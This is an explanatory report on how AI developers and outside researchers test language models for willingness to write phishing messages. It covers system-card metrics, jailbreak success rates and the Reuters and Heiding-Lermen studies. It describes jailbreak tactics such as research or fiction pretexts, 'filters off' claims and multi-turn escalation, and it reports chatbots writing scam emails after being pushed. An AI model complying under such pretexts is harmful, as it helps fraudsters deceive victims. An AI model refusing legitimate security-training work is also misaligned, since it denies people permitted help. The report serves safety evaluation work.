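# Testing AI Models for Phishing Misuse Before Release

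## Phishing, guardrails and what a release test measures

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank or an employer, to get the recipient to click a link, give up information or send money. Spear phishing is tailored to one person, with details such as their job or home town. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent messages of almost any kind, and developers check before release whether a new model will write phishing messages. This check is a pre-deployment misuse test, which measures whether a model helps with requests that its developer's rules forbid. The results usually appear in a system card, a report published with the model that describes its capabilities and safety tests.

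Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names two legal regimes, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both focus on catastrophic or systemic risks, and ordinary phishing may fall outside them. In practice, developers base most of their phishing tests on their own usage policies.

### What a model can contribute to a fraud

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies of phishing text from language models, lists the standard parts of a phishing message: a pretext (the invented situation or identity); an inducement that names the action wanted; cues that press for compliance, such as a deadline; and a link or similar device that makes the action possible. A model can write all of this for an email, a text message or a phone script, translate it, and reply to a victim who writes back. Other parts of the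 crime, such as registering a web domain, delivering the messages and collecting the stolen passwords, involve more than writing.

Much of today's testing goes back to two documents from 2023. For one of them, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March, outside experts tested whether GPT-4 improved on existing tools for choosing targets and phishing them. They found it was "not a ready-made upgrade" because it struggled to list targets and to work recent facts into a message. But when given background on a target, it drafted realistic text, and one expert used it to write tailored emails to a company's employees.

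The experts' comparison with existing tools measures uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with what is already available, such as web search. Suppose a scammer with a search engine and some old templates needs four hours to write fifty tailored emails. If the same scammer needs only twenty minutes with the model, and the emails fool just as many people, the model provides a large uplift in speed but none in persuasiveness.

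The main finding of *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) also concerned time and money. Hazell, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, had GPT-4 write a short program to copy the Wikipedia page of every British member of parliament elected in 2019. GPT-3.5, an older model, turned the pages into biographies, and OpenAI's models then wrote unique messages for more than 600 members. A GPT-3.5 email cost less than a cent, and Hazell estimated that the Claude model of the day could write a thousand emails for $10 in under two hours. Hazell conceded that parts of the emails were contrived, but the economics matter more than the prose. Fraudsters who must research each victim by hand will pursue only the richest or most powerful, but at a cent per victim they can afford to tailor messages to everybody else too.

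GPT-4's trouble finding targets doesn't reliably predict how current models will perform, because many can search the web and act through a user's accounts. The US Government Accountability Office warned in *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025) that generative AI paired with more autonomous systems could both create and deliver phishing emails.

### The layers of guardrail

A guardrail is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Commercial chatbots have several, one on top of another.

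The first guardrail is refusal training. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on judgments of its answers so that it declines certain requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so its effect is present wherever the model is run.

Developers also place instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of every conversation in a product. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for claude.ai, its chat service. That prompt instructs the model to help by default and to decline only where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm".

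Filters are separate programs, often language models themselves, that read a request or an answer and can block it. OpenAI has released models called gpt-oss-safeguard that sort content according to a written policy. When Anthropic's filters for the model Claude Fable 5 detect a request on certain topics, an older model answers instead. The launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists these topics as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable 5's answers), but not fraud. A phishing request might count as cybersecurity, but a scam letter with no malicious code may well pass.

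Finally, the developer monitors accounts. OpenAI says it uses trained refusals, then classifiers, then "offline detection and threat disruption", and treats accounts it considers higher risk more strictly.

A test of the bare model covers its refusal training but not the other safeguards. OpenAI ran the main safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without system-level safeguards, and Anthropic likewise leaves out its live detectors and offline monitoring. Anthropic also reports results with the claude.ai instructions in place, which gives some idea of how much one extra layer helps. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the bare model gave no harmful help on 94.67% of forbidden requests, and the model with those instructions on 99.53%, or roughly 53 failures per thousand requests against 5. These figures pool 16 policy areas and seven languages, so they don't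 measure phishing in particular.

The bare score is more than a pessimistic estimate, because models are also used without the claude.ai instructions. A business that builds its own service on the model has to write its own. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, the refusal training may be the only guardrail, and a user can train it away. Hazell warned in 2023 that a model's maker loses most of its power to intervene once people run the model on their own machines.

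### A test from start to finish

A tester might write 200 forbidden requests, such as one for a message that poses as the tax office to collect card numbers and another for a fake bank alert in Korean. The tester might add 100 legitimate requests that resemble them, such as a bank's real fraud alert, a staff training exercise on phishing, or a student's question about why fake parcel notices work. Developers' own test suites contain more than this. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic added ambiguous requests and whole conversations in which a simulated user steers the model towards harm over several turns.

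The tester sends every request to the model and stores the answers, which a person or a program then has to score. Searching the answers for phrases like "I can't help with that" is easy but unreliable. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), a study of scams aimed at older people, gives the reason: models often produce the harmful text and attach a disclaimer, or dodge the request without refusing it. Testers therefore use a grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria.

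Testers choose how strict their grading criteria are, and that choice affects the score. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and counts some answers about drugs as failures because they include procedural detail, even though they discourage drug use. A comparable phishing answer would decline to write a fake invoice but then explain what makes fake invoices convincing, and two reasonable testers could grade it differently.

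If the grader finds harmful help in 10 of the 200 answers to forbidden requests, the harmless response rate, which is the share of those answers that give no harmful help, is 95%. OpenAI reports a similar measure, the safe completion rate, which checks the model's actions as well as its words. If the model also refuses 3 of the 100 legitimate requests, its over-refusal rate is 3%. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate but would be useless, with an over-refusal rate of 100%.

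A score of 95% depends on which requests went into the test, so it does not mean that one fraudster in twenty gets help. The same model would score higher on an easier set. OpenAI builds its main benchmark around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Besides asking plainly, a tester can try a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging requests so that a model gives help it was trained to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output. Studies define success differently, which can change the rate a lot. For example, a tester might try 10 jailbreaks on each of 20 forbidden requests, for 200 attempts in all. If 30 attempts work, the rate is 15%. But if those 30 are spread over 12 of the requests, an attacker who keeps trying gets 12 of the 20 things he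 wanted, and a study that counts by request will report 60%.

Click rates come from a different kind of study, one with human recipients. If 100 people receive three messages each and 15 of them click on a total of 24 messages, the click rate could be reported as 8% of messages or 15% of recipients. A click rate is nearly useless if readers can't tell which was counted.

### Four questions that get mixed up

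These measures answer different questions, though news reports and sometimes the studies themselves run them together.

| Question | What the tester needs | Usual measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model write a good phishing email? | A version that does not refuse | Expert judgment, uplift |
| Will it? | The release version and plain requests | Harmless response rate, over-refusal rate |
| Can someone make it? | The release version and a determined attacker | Attack success rate |
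| Does the email deceive anyone? | Human recipients | Click rate |

Developers find out what a model can do by testing a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic describes as one without any safeguards. OpenAI did much the same before releasing GPT-4, by giving outside experts access to an early version with few mitigations. A model's refusal rate does not measure its skill, because a very capable model may refuse every plain request while a weak open-weight model complies every time and writes something clumsy.

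A model's skill in a test also doesn't establish how well it would work on real people. Anthropic tested whether its models could conduct an online influence campaign, and the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1) scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Hazell's study showed that the models could write plausible phishing messages cheaply and that simple rephrasing got past their refusals. It is sometimes cited as proof that AI phishing works, but it included no evidence of how members of parliament reacted.

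### The same words, honest or not

A thief and a supplier that has switched banks could both send the message "Our bank details have changed. Please pay this month's invoice to the account below." The two texts may differ only in the account number, and a model cannot determine whose account it is.

Phishing emails are harder to recognise as harmful than many other forbidden outputs, such as incitement to violence, which is objectionable on its face. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessment of harmful content for GPT-4 left out the context of use, so it concentrated on material that could cause harm in any context. That approach suits phishing poorly because a good phishing email resembles ordinary business mail. Hazell observed that models have a hard time telling a request for a spear phishing email from a request for a marketing email. GAO says more generally that generative AI "cannot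 easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions or use".

Testers therefore have to choose whether the forbidden requests state their purpose. If they do ("write an email that tricks pensioners into..."), the test measures how the model responds to people who announce that they are criminals, which real fraudsters need not do. GPT-4's training led it to refuse direct requests for spear phishing emails, but Hazell got them anyway by describing the qualities the message should have. Three years later the problem persists in a milder form. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's failures in several areas clustered in requests disguised as mockups or fiction.

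Alternatively, the tester can remove the stated purpose from the request. But then the grader has no grounds for marking the answer harmful, since the same request could appear among the legitimate look-alikes. If the developer trains the model to refuse it anyway, the model will refuse honest suppliers as well as thieves, and the over-refusal rate will rise.

Evidence of intent more often lies in how someone uses the model. One letter about changed bank details is unremarkable, but forty in an afternoon, each in the name of a different supplier, would be suspicious. Only guardrails that monitor activity across conversations can catch that pattern, and a test of the model alone doesn't include them. In 2023, Hazell recommended focusing on controlled access that lets a provider trace messages back to an account, because training or filtering the ability out of the model would probably also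 harm its honest uses.

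## Developers' own tests before release

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Anthropic chooses test requests for each area of its usage policy, while OpenAI uses real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. Both companies treat fraud as misuse, but neither card directly reports how often the model will write a phishing email, so readers have to infer this from tests of other things.

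### Claude Opus 5 on single requests

In Anthropic's basic single-turn test, the model receives one request and gives one answer. For Opus 5, Anthropic used requests forbidden under 16 areas of its usage policy, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It also used legitimate requests on the same sensitive subjects. It first sent both sets with no system prompt through the programming interface, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Then it repeated the test with a near-final version of the claude.ai instructions.

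| Model | Harmless responses, interface | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, interface | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

Opus 5 gave harmful help on about 37 of every 1,000 forbidden requests through the interface, and on about 15 of every 1,000 on claude.ai. It also refused more legitimate requests on claude.ai, roughly one in 210 compared with one in 1,100 through the interface. The instructions may not account for all of these differences, because the interface results combine runs with and without reasoning before the answer, while on claude.ai the model always reasons first.

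Opus 5 had the lowest harmless response rate of the four models through the interface, which Anthropic attributed mainly to drugs and disordered eating. In September the rate for Fable 5.1 was lower still, and Anthropic again attributed most of the drop to drugs. The overall rate therefore fell in two successive releases for reasons that, according to Anthropic, had little to do with fraud.

### What an average over 16 areas can hide

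Suppose a test has 100 forbidden requests in each of 16 areas, one of which is fraud. A model gives 98 harmless answers in each of the other 15 areas but only 71 in fraud. Overall, 1,541 of its 1,600 answers are harmless, or 96.3%, which is almost exactly Opus 5's score. So a model that helped with nearly three in ten fraud requests could have the same overall score as one that did equally well in every area. If the model scored 100% in the other 15 areas, its fraud score could be as low as 41% without changing the average.

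There is no sign that Opus 5 does this badly on fraud. But Anthropic's explanation doesn't rule it out, because it accounts only for the gap between Opus 5 and other recent models. If all of them were equally weak on fraud, their averages would all drop by the same amount, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the weakness. Averaging over languages can hide a weakness too. Six languages at 98% and a seventh at 86% would also average 96.3%.

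Anthropic publishes separate scores for several topics. In the Opus 5 card, the model scored 100% on both child safety and elections and 99.28% on suicide and self-harm, on single requests through the interface. The later card for Fable 5.1 also lists a score of 96.89% for Opus 5 on disordered eating. Neither card has a comparable section on fraud or phishing.

Anthropic's election test would be a workable template for a phishing test. It consists of 300 forbidden and 300 legitimate requests that reflect patterns in real use. A phishing test of that size would give a usable but rough estimate of a model's failure rate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a model with no failures in 300 independent requests could still have a true failure rate of about 1%.

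Comparing the average score across system cards also reveals little, because the test keeps changing. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98.76% in 2025 on an English-only test to which the company had recently added policy areas and new prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 99.78%. The review *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* called the test saturated at that point, meaning that scores were too close to 100% to tell models apart. Early in 2026, Anthropic added a set of harder experimental tests. Opus 5's 96.34% comes from a later version of the test, so it doesn't show that Opus 5 is less safe than Opus 4.5.

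### Conversations with a simulated user

Many frauds take more than one message to prepare, so Anthropic also tests whole conversations. Its policy experts specify who a synthetic user is, what they want and which tactics they try. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes the user's messages. Anthropic grades each conversation against criteria for its risk area and reports the appropriate response rate, the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

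A phishing script for this kind of test might begin with a bookkeeper asking how suppliers usually announce new bank details. The bookkeeper then asks for a template, then a version in the style of a particular supplier, and finally a way to discourage the customer from phoning to check. The model has already written the letter before it receives the last request, which is the only plainly suspicious one.

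A model can do well on single requests and noticeably worse in conversations, because one bad reply fails the whole conversation. If it handled each reply correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get through ten replies without a mistake only 82% of the time. Opus 5 showed such a gap, scoring 100% on single requests about both child safety and elections, but 86% and 91% respectively in conversations through the interface. The claude.ai setting raised the child safety score to 99% but left the election score at 91%. Anthropic warns against comparing areas because each has its own grading criteria, and for the same reason a fraud score can't be worked out from these numbers.

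The closest test to the kind needed for phishing appeared with Fable 5.1 and covers influence operations, which are campaigns that use fake accounts to sway opinion. Anthropic wrote sixteen scenarios and ran ten conversations for each. The simulated user reveals the deception gradually, and many of the tasks look like office work, such as editing copy, sorting posts or debugging code. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure, even if the model stops before the end. In these conversations, Fable 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

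A simulated user's tactics are limited by its specification and by the model that plays it. Real fraudsters have money at stake and can learn from each other's successes, so they may find approaches that neither the experts nor Opus 4.6 came up with.

### Mockups, fiction and other innocent framings

The weakness that Anthropic found in Opus 5, to requests disguised as mockups or fiction, matters more for phishing than for many other subjects. Unlike a murder in a novel, a mockup of a phishing email can be used to do real harm. If a designer asks for a sample bank alert for a portfolio, a thief could send the result to victims without changing it.

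In one of Anthropic's election tests, a user asked Fable 5.1 for a scene in a novel that involved a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model rightly worked on the scene but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the story. The same approach would also suit a crime writer's request for a convincing scam email.

The model was less dependable over long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers read the transcripts and found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set. They also thought it was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to harmful requests presented as legitimate, such as an academic or historical exercise.

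Refusals can also reveal information that helps attackers. Opus 5 gives longer explanations than Opus 4.8 did, which Anthropic mostly regards as an improvement. But in one case, it declined to help with coordinated fake posting on social media and explained its reasons so fully that a user could have learned how platforms detect the accounts involved. A refusal that listed the features mail filters use to recognise scams would similarly help a phisher.

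### GPT-6 Astra and deliberately hard cases

OpenAI had the same saturation problem as Anthropic. Its older "Standard" tests had become too easy to show meaningful differences between models. For example, two models that score 99.6% and 99.7% on 1,000 requests differ by only one answer. OpenAI replaced these tests with Production Benchmarks, sets of conversations that represent challenging examples from its own service.

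For phishing, conversations based on real use have an advantage over requests that a tester makes up, because they should preserve the evasions that fraudsters try. However, OpenAI can include only the misuse it has noticed. If a fraudster's request for a letter about changed bank details looked like ordinary business and raised no suspicion, it would not have reached the benchmark.

Building a test from past failures also tends to overstate how much a newer model has improved. Suppose two models each mishandle 20 requests out of 1,000, and only five of those requests are the same. On a benchmark made from the older model's 20 failures, the older model will score 0% and the newer one 75%, although they are equally safe across the whole thousand. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, which used prompts designed to defeat earlier models. It reports that Astra did as well as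 or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all its safety evaluations. Some of the gain on the Production Benchmarks could come from this effect, depending on which models' failures were used as the hard cases.

OpenAI ran these tests without system-level safeguards to learn whether the model's own behaviour was good enough. A strong filter could otherwise hide a weak model until the filter failed. OpenAI continues to monitor the same categories after launch to see how the model performs in ordinary use.

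The company divides its results into safety categories, which reduces the averaging problem, but each category's score is still an average over everything in it. A category for illicit behaviour, for example, might combine phishing with shoplifting and forged prescriptions, and a model could be good at spotting the other two but not phishing.

OpenAI also plotted safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both, refusing fewer harmless requests and adding fewer judgmental caveats. This is better evidence than a rise in safety alone. The review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* explains the result by arguing that the main difficulty in such cases is now making the model smart enough, with the right tools, to work out the proper response, rather than getting it to follow the policy.

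More capable models seem to be better at recognizing misuse in many subjects, but this is only partly true for phishing. A more capable model will notice that a "portfolio mockup" includes a working link and a real bank's name, but it still won't be able to tell whose account number is in an ordinary payment letter.

A longer history sometimes reveals a harmful purpose that no single message does. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations of this kind, then repeated the test with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Astra improved on all of these sets. They covered self-harm and violence, but fraud often has the same structure, and a similar test could show whether the model starts treating the exchange as suspicious at the fifth supplier's letter or the fortieth.

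### When the model can act as well as write

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task. A fraudster with a capable agent could have it research a victim, prepare a false invoice and send the message. A test that covers only the final text would miss most of these steps.

Anthropic gives the model control of a computer in a sealed test environment and asks it to carry out 112 harmful tasks. The tasks fall into three groups: surveillance and unauthorised data collection, producing and distributing harmful content, and abuse at scale. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks (all but seven), compared with 81.70% for Opus 4.8 (all but about twenty).

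Anthropic says the gains came mostly in tasks that asked the model to compile information on private individuals or produce fraudulent documents. Both are closely related to phishing, since attackers use personal information to tailor their messages and might attach fraudulent documents. This is the most specific evidence of improvement on fraud in the Opus 5 card, but Anthropic gives no separate refusal rate for those tasks, and with only 112 tasks in total, there must be few of each kind.

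The improvement did not carry over to the next release. On the same 112 tasks, the September model behind Fable 5.1 refused 96 (85.71%) and complied with 16, making it less strict than the July model.

Anthropic runs another test in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The test includes 61 forbidden requests, for things like malware, attacks that flood a website with traffic, and hidden monitoring software. Another 61 requests are sensitive but permitted, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each request ten times. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the forbidden runs and helped with 99.82% of the permitted ones. Anthropic's published examples don't mention phishing, though code for a fake login page would fit in such a test.

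Two months later, the Fable 5.1 card listed the same Opus 5 at 83.6% on the forbidden requests. Anthropic attributes such changes to updates in the evaluation. Opus 5's score fell by more than five points, while the best and worst of the four models in the original test were only about three points apart. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same card.

OpenAI's counterpart is its Agentic Safe Completion evaluations, which it also based on challenging examples from real use. They cover the model's actions as well as its final message. Suppose an agent with access to a user's mail sends 30 fake parcel notices, then declines to send more because they look like a scam. A grader who read only the last message would record a refusal and miss the 30 phishing emails already sent. One group of these tests uses chats in which the model can take actions in outside services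 the user has connected.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra handles harmful agentic requests, including requests to commit fraud or help plan violent attacks, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no number for this claim, so it is unclear how often Astra still helps with such requests.

### The security trainer and the thief

Many organisations send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks and to teach them what to look for. These emails need to be convincing. Writing them is harder if a model refuses to help, and if it produces only clumsy examples, staff learn to spot only clumsy fraud.

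A security trainer and a thief can send a model the same request, word for word. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a simulated phishing email in one month, and 950 are trainers while 50 are thieves posing as trainers. Refusing everyone would stop the thieves but also turn away the 950 trainers, while helping everyone would help the thieves too. The model could ask for a company name or a reason, but the thieves can also supply those.

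An over-refusal rate shows how a developer has handled this conflict only if the legitimate requests tested include some like the trainer's. Opus 5's 0.09% is also an average, covering 16 policy areas. A model could refuse every phishing trainer in the test and still have a very low overall rate if such requests were rare. There is some evidence that refusals cluster by topic. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that the model declined only 0.23% of legitimate requests overall, but that these were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

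In the Opus 5 card's Claude Code results, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of forbidden runs, somewhat more than Opus 5, but succeeded on only 91.55% of permitted ones. Over 610 runs of each kind, Sonnet 5 refused about 20 more malicious requests than Opus 5 and failed to help with about 50 more legitimate ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm the malicious requests could do. Failing to help with 50 legitimate requests might be justified if it stops 20 pieces of working malware, but probably not if it only stops 20 scam emails that the sender could have copied from an old template.

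The same review of Opus 4.5 found the refusals tolerable partly because users can usually persuade Claude to reverse a mistaken one. The trainer can get the email by explaining that the security team has approved the exercise, but a thief can say the same. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the system card*, a review of the September release, reports that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, is relatively weak in this area because it accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

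It may be better to check the claim outside the conversation. Anthropic already does this for some technical work. Organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to its less restricted Mythos models (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A similar arrangement for firms that run phishing exercises would let the developer set a stricter default for everyone else. It would cause small employers some trouble, since a school with one IT technician is less likely to apply than a large security company.

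### Reporting results with and without mitigations

A developer can report on three versions of a product: the model with little or no training to refuse, the trained model on its own, and the trained model with its filters and monitoring. Most of the figures above are for the trained model on its own, while the claude.ai figures are for the trained model with a system prompt.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish test results from before and after all safety measures, including refusal training, because either set of results alone can mislead. A model may seem safe only because it isn't yet capable of much harm, so nobody learns whether its guardrails would hold in a more capable successor. Or its guardrails may test well while nobody knows how much damage an attacker could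 do by getting around them, retraining the model or stealing an unprotected copy.

In an example involving chemical weapons, researchers tested both how much models knew and how often they complied with dangerous requests. Since the researchers had no access to models without safety measures, they measured knowledge with a chemistry quiz harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the quiz, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but scored only 55% and 45% on the quiz. Both measures were needed to distinguish o1 from the other three models.

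Bowen and colleagues stress that this was a demonstration and that the risk thresholds they applied were arbitrary. Their survey of company practice is also dated, because the models it covers are now old. They found that OpenAI had reported both capabilities and the finished model's behaviour for o1, Anthropic had reported only capabilities, Google had reported only the finished model's behaviour, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

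Testing a model without refusals would add little to what is known about its ability to write phishing messages, because Hazell had already shown that models could produce plausible spear phishing messages. Such a test would be more informative for a whole operation, in which an agent finds the victims, writes to them, answers their replies and adapts when a mail provider blocks an account. Developers could then say how much a criminal would gain by getting past the guardrails, which a refusal rate does not measure.

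Anthropic does something close to this for influence operations. It puts a helpful-only model in a simulated social media environment, with account bans and posting limits, and has it run a campaign lasting several weeks. The helpful-only Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in the two scenarios, and Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. The fully trained model refused to take part. Together, these results show both what the model could do and whether it will, which is what Bowen and colleagues asked for. Neither the Opus 5 card nor the Fable 5.1 card describes a comparable test for fraud.

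OpenAI estimates ability differently when a trained model refuses. In its biology tests for Astra, it counted refusals as successes, which gives an upper limit on what the model could have done. This method takes little work, but it becomes less useful as refusals increase, because the limit increasingly measures how often the model refused. If a model refused 90 of 100 phishing tasks and completed four of the other ten, the upper limit would be 94%.

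Tests of the full product, with every filter running, are most thorough in cybersecurity. For Opus 5, Anthropic measured how much harmful cyber activity its live classifiers flagged and hired outside testers to attack the complete system. The same measurement for scam messages would help people judge the risk of phishing through claude.ai, because it would show whether the filters catch those the model doesn't refuse to write.

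Anthropic's November release follows the same broad plan. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the new system card, which again has sections on harmlessness, agent safety and malicious influence campaigns. The launch announcement describes Fable 5.2's strong safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology but, like the Fable 5 announcement, doesn't list fraud.

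## Outside tests with single requests

Researchers and journalists outside the companies have tested whether models will write phishing messages. Most of these tests resemble Anthropic's single-turn test. They give separate results for fraud, which the system cards do not, but they are often smaller and their scoring is less well documented.

### Six models and four ways of asking

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (November 2025), Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek's Chat v3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They prepared 40 requests for messages aimed at older people, in four groups of ten. In one group, they asked openly for phishing emails. In another, they claimed an official purpose, such as university research. In a third, they gave no reason and asked for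 messages such as a plea for money from a grandchild in trouble. In the last, they told the model that its safety filters were off.

Each model received every request once through the API, for 240 answers in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, with instructions to count any phishing message as a failure, even one labelled as educational. An answer counted as a refusal if it stayed vague or switched to explaining how people can protect themselves.

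Claude and GPT-5 complied least. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more groups, and several complied with nearly every request in a group. Heiding and Lermen consider this inadequate because a user who is refused can easily try again or reword the request.

### How much ten requests can establish

Ten requests per group is a small sample. If a model complies with seven of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 40% to 89%. A model that refuses all ten might still comply with a quarter of similar requests. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Heiding and Lermen used a Grok model to generate variations on requests written by people, so some of the ten may be very similar to each other.

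The 70% figure also describes each model's worst groups, which exaggerates weakness when the groups are small. A model that complied with half of all such requests, regardless of phrasing, would comply with at least seven out of ten in at least one of the four groups 53% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain near-total compliance, so the experiment is good evidence that some of the models had weak guardrails, but much weaker evidence for ranking the four models that did badly.

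The requests that give no reason could also come from honest users. A grandchild who really is stranded might ask for help with the same message. Apart from its odd opening, one of the published examples from the "filters off" group asks for a message that a clinic might send, about verifying Medicare coverage with a link. Heiding and Lermen included no legitimate requests for comparison, so they could not calculate an over-refusal rate. Claude and GPT-5 may have been better at recognising fraud, or they may have been more likely to refuse any message of this kind.

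The grading counted a clumsy message the same as a persuasive one. This is defensible for a test of willingness, and plain messages can work. When told that the goal was to scam people, Meta AI wrote a few bland sentences about free coffee at a charity event, and the email got clicks in the later trial with older volunteers.

The paper reports no check of the grader against human judgment. With ten requests in a group, one misgraded answer moves the score by ten percentage points. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), which tests models in whole scam conversations, includes such a check. A person labelled 100 conversations without seeing the model names or the automated labels, and agreed with the grader model on 94% of outcomes. Heiding and Lermen's grader may have agreed with a person at least as often, since it is probably easier to judge whether an answer contains a phishing email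 than how a conversation ended.

### What reporters found by hand

Heiding also worked with Reuters reporters, who tested the public chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025. The chatbots mostly refused requests that made the fraudulent purpose clear, except for Grok, which wrote a fake charity appeal when asked for a phishing email. The others helped when a reporter offered a thin pretext, such as research on phishing or a novel about a scam operation.

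ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek each refused at first to write fake tax demands or bank alerts, then wrote them when told the messages were for research. Meta AI refused to write deceptive emails aimed at older people, and refused again when the reporter said they were for a novel. It wrote two emails after the reporter repeated the claim.

ChatGPT, running GPT-5, complied after even less persuasion. It first refused to write emails luring older people into donating to a fake charity, correctly calling the idea a scam. When the reporter replied "Please help", it wrote three fundraising emails for a fictional non-profit, with places for links, and described them as ethical. A real charity could have sent similar emails, so only the earlier request showed that these were meant for a scam.

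Some of the chatbots' refusals also varied from one session to the next. Grok declined to write an email persuading older people to hand over their life savings, but a few minutes later, in a new session, it answered the same request with an email asking for bank details and Social Security numbers. ChatGPT and Meta AI were similarly inconsistent with a reporter posing as a novelist, while Claude and Gemini refused that request every time. But Gemini turned down one reporter who claimed to study phishing and, on the same day, helped another who asked for much the same thing.

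Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. If a model refuses a request for a phishing message four times in five, someone who tries it in five separate sessions has a 67% chance of getting the message at least once. Heiding and Lermen sent each request once, which measured the chance of success on a first attempt. Repeating each request several times would have shown which refusals were consistent.

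The two investigations give different impressions of GPT-5. It was one of the two most resistant models in the experiment, yet Reuters had "little trouble" getting phishing emails from it. This may be because the reporters could argue with a refusal, while the experiment ended after one answer. The reporters also used ChatGPT rather than the programming interface. Their article doesn't give the number of attempts, so its examples prove that these failures happened but not how often. In the blog post *Jailbreaking AI models to phish elderly victims*, Lermen writes that simple jailbreaks worked well on Meta's and Google's systems, while ChatGPT and Claude "appeared a bit safer".

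### How the companies replied

Google told Reuters that some of Gemini's answers had broken its policies and that it had retrained the chatbot and added safeguards, which it declined to describe. The retraining might have made Gemini better at recognising scams in general, or it might only have taught Gemini to refuse requests much like the reporters'. Testers would need a new set of scam requests to find out which, and some legitimate requests to check that Gemini hadn't simply become more restrictive.

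Anthropic said that its usage policy prohibits phishing and that it may suspend or close the accounts of people who use Claude for it. OpenAI declined to comment on the test results but said that its models refuse requests that break its fraud rules and that investigators look for abuse and cut off violators. Meta said that it invests in safeguards and keeps stress-testing its products. xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond. No company gave a refusal rate for phishing.

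Anthropic and OpenAI have a fair point about account monitoring, which sending a few messages barely tests. But monitoring works after the fact, and a scammer may need only one good email, which they can send to thousands of people without further help from the model.

Commercial pressure also limits how strict a company will be, because chatbots that refuse too many honest requests lose users to competitors. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that having the least restrictive policies is an advantage in attracting traffic.

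### Answering a request and producing something usable

The companies' monitoring does not cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) tested eight such models offline with 800 phishing requests, divided equally among fake web pages, emails, text messages and scripts for phone calls. They drew these from 70,015 phishing and legitimate requests that they had generated with other language models, based on about 42 scenarios from records of real campaigns.

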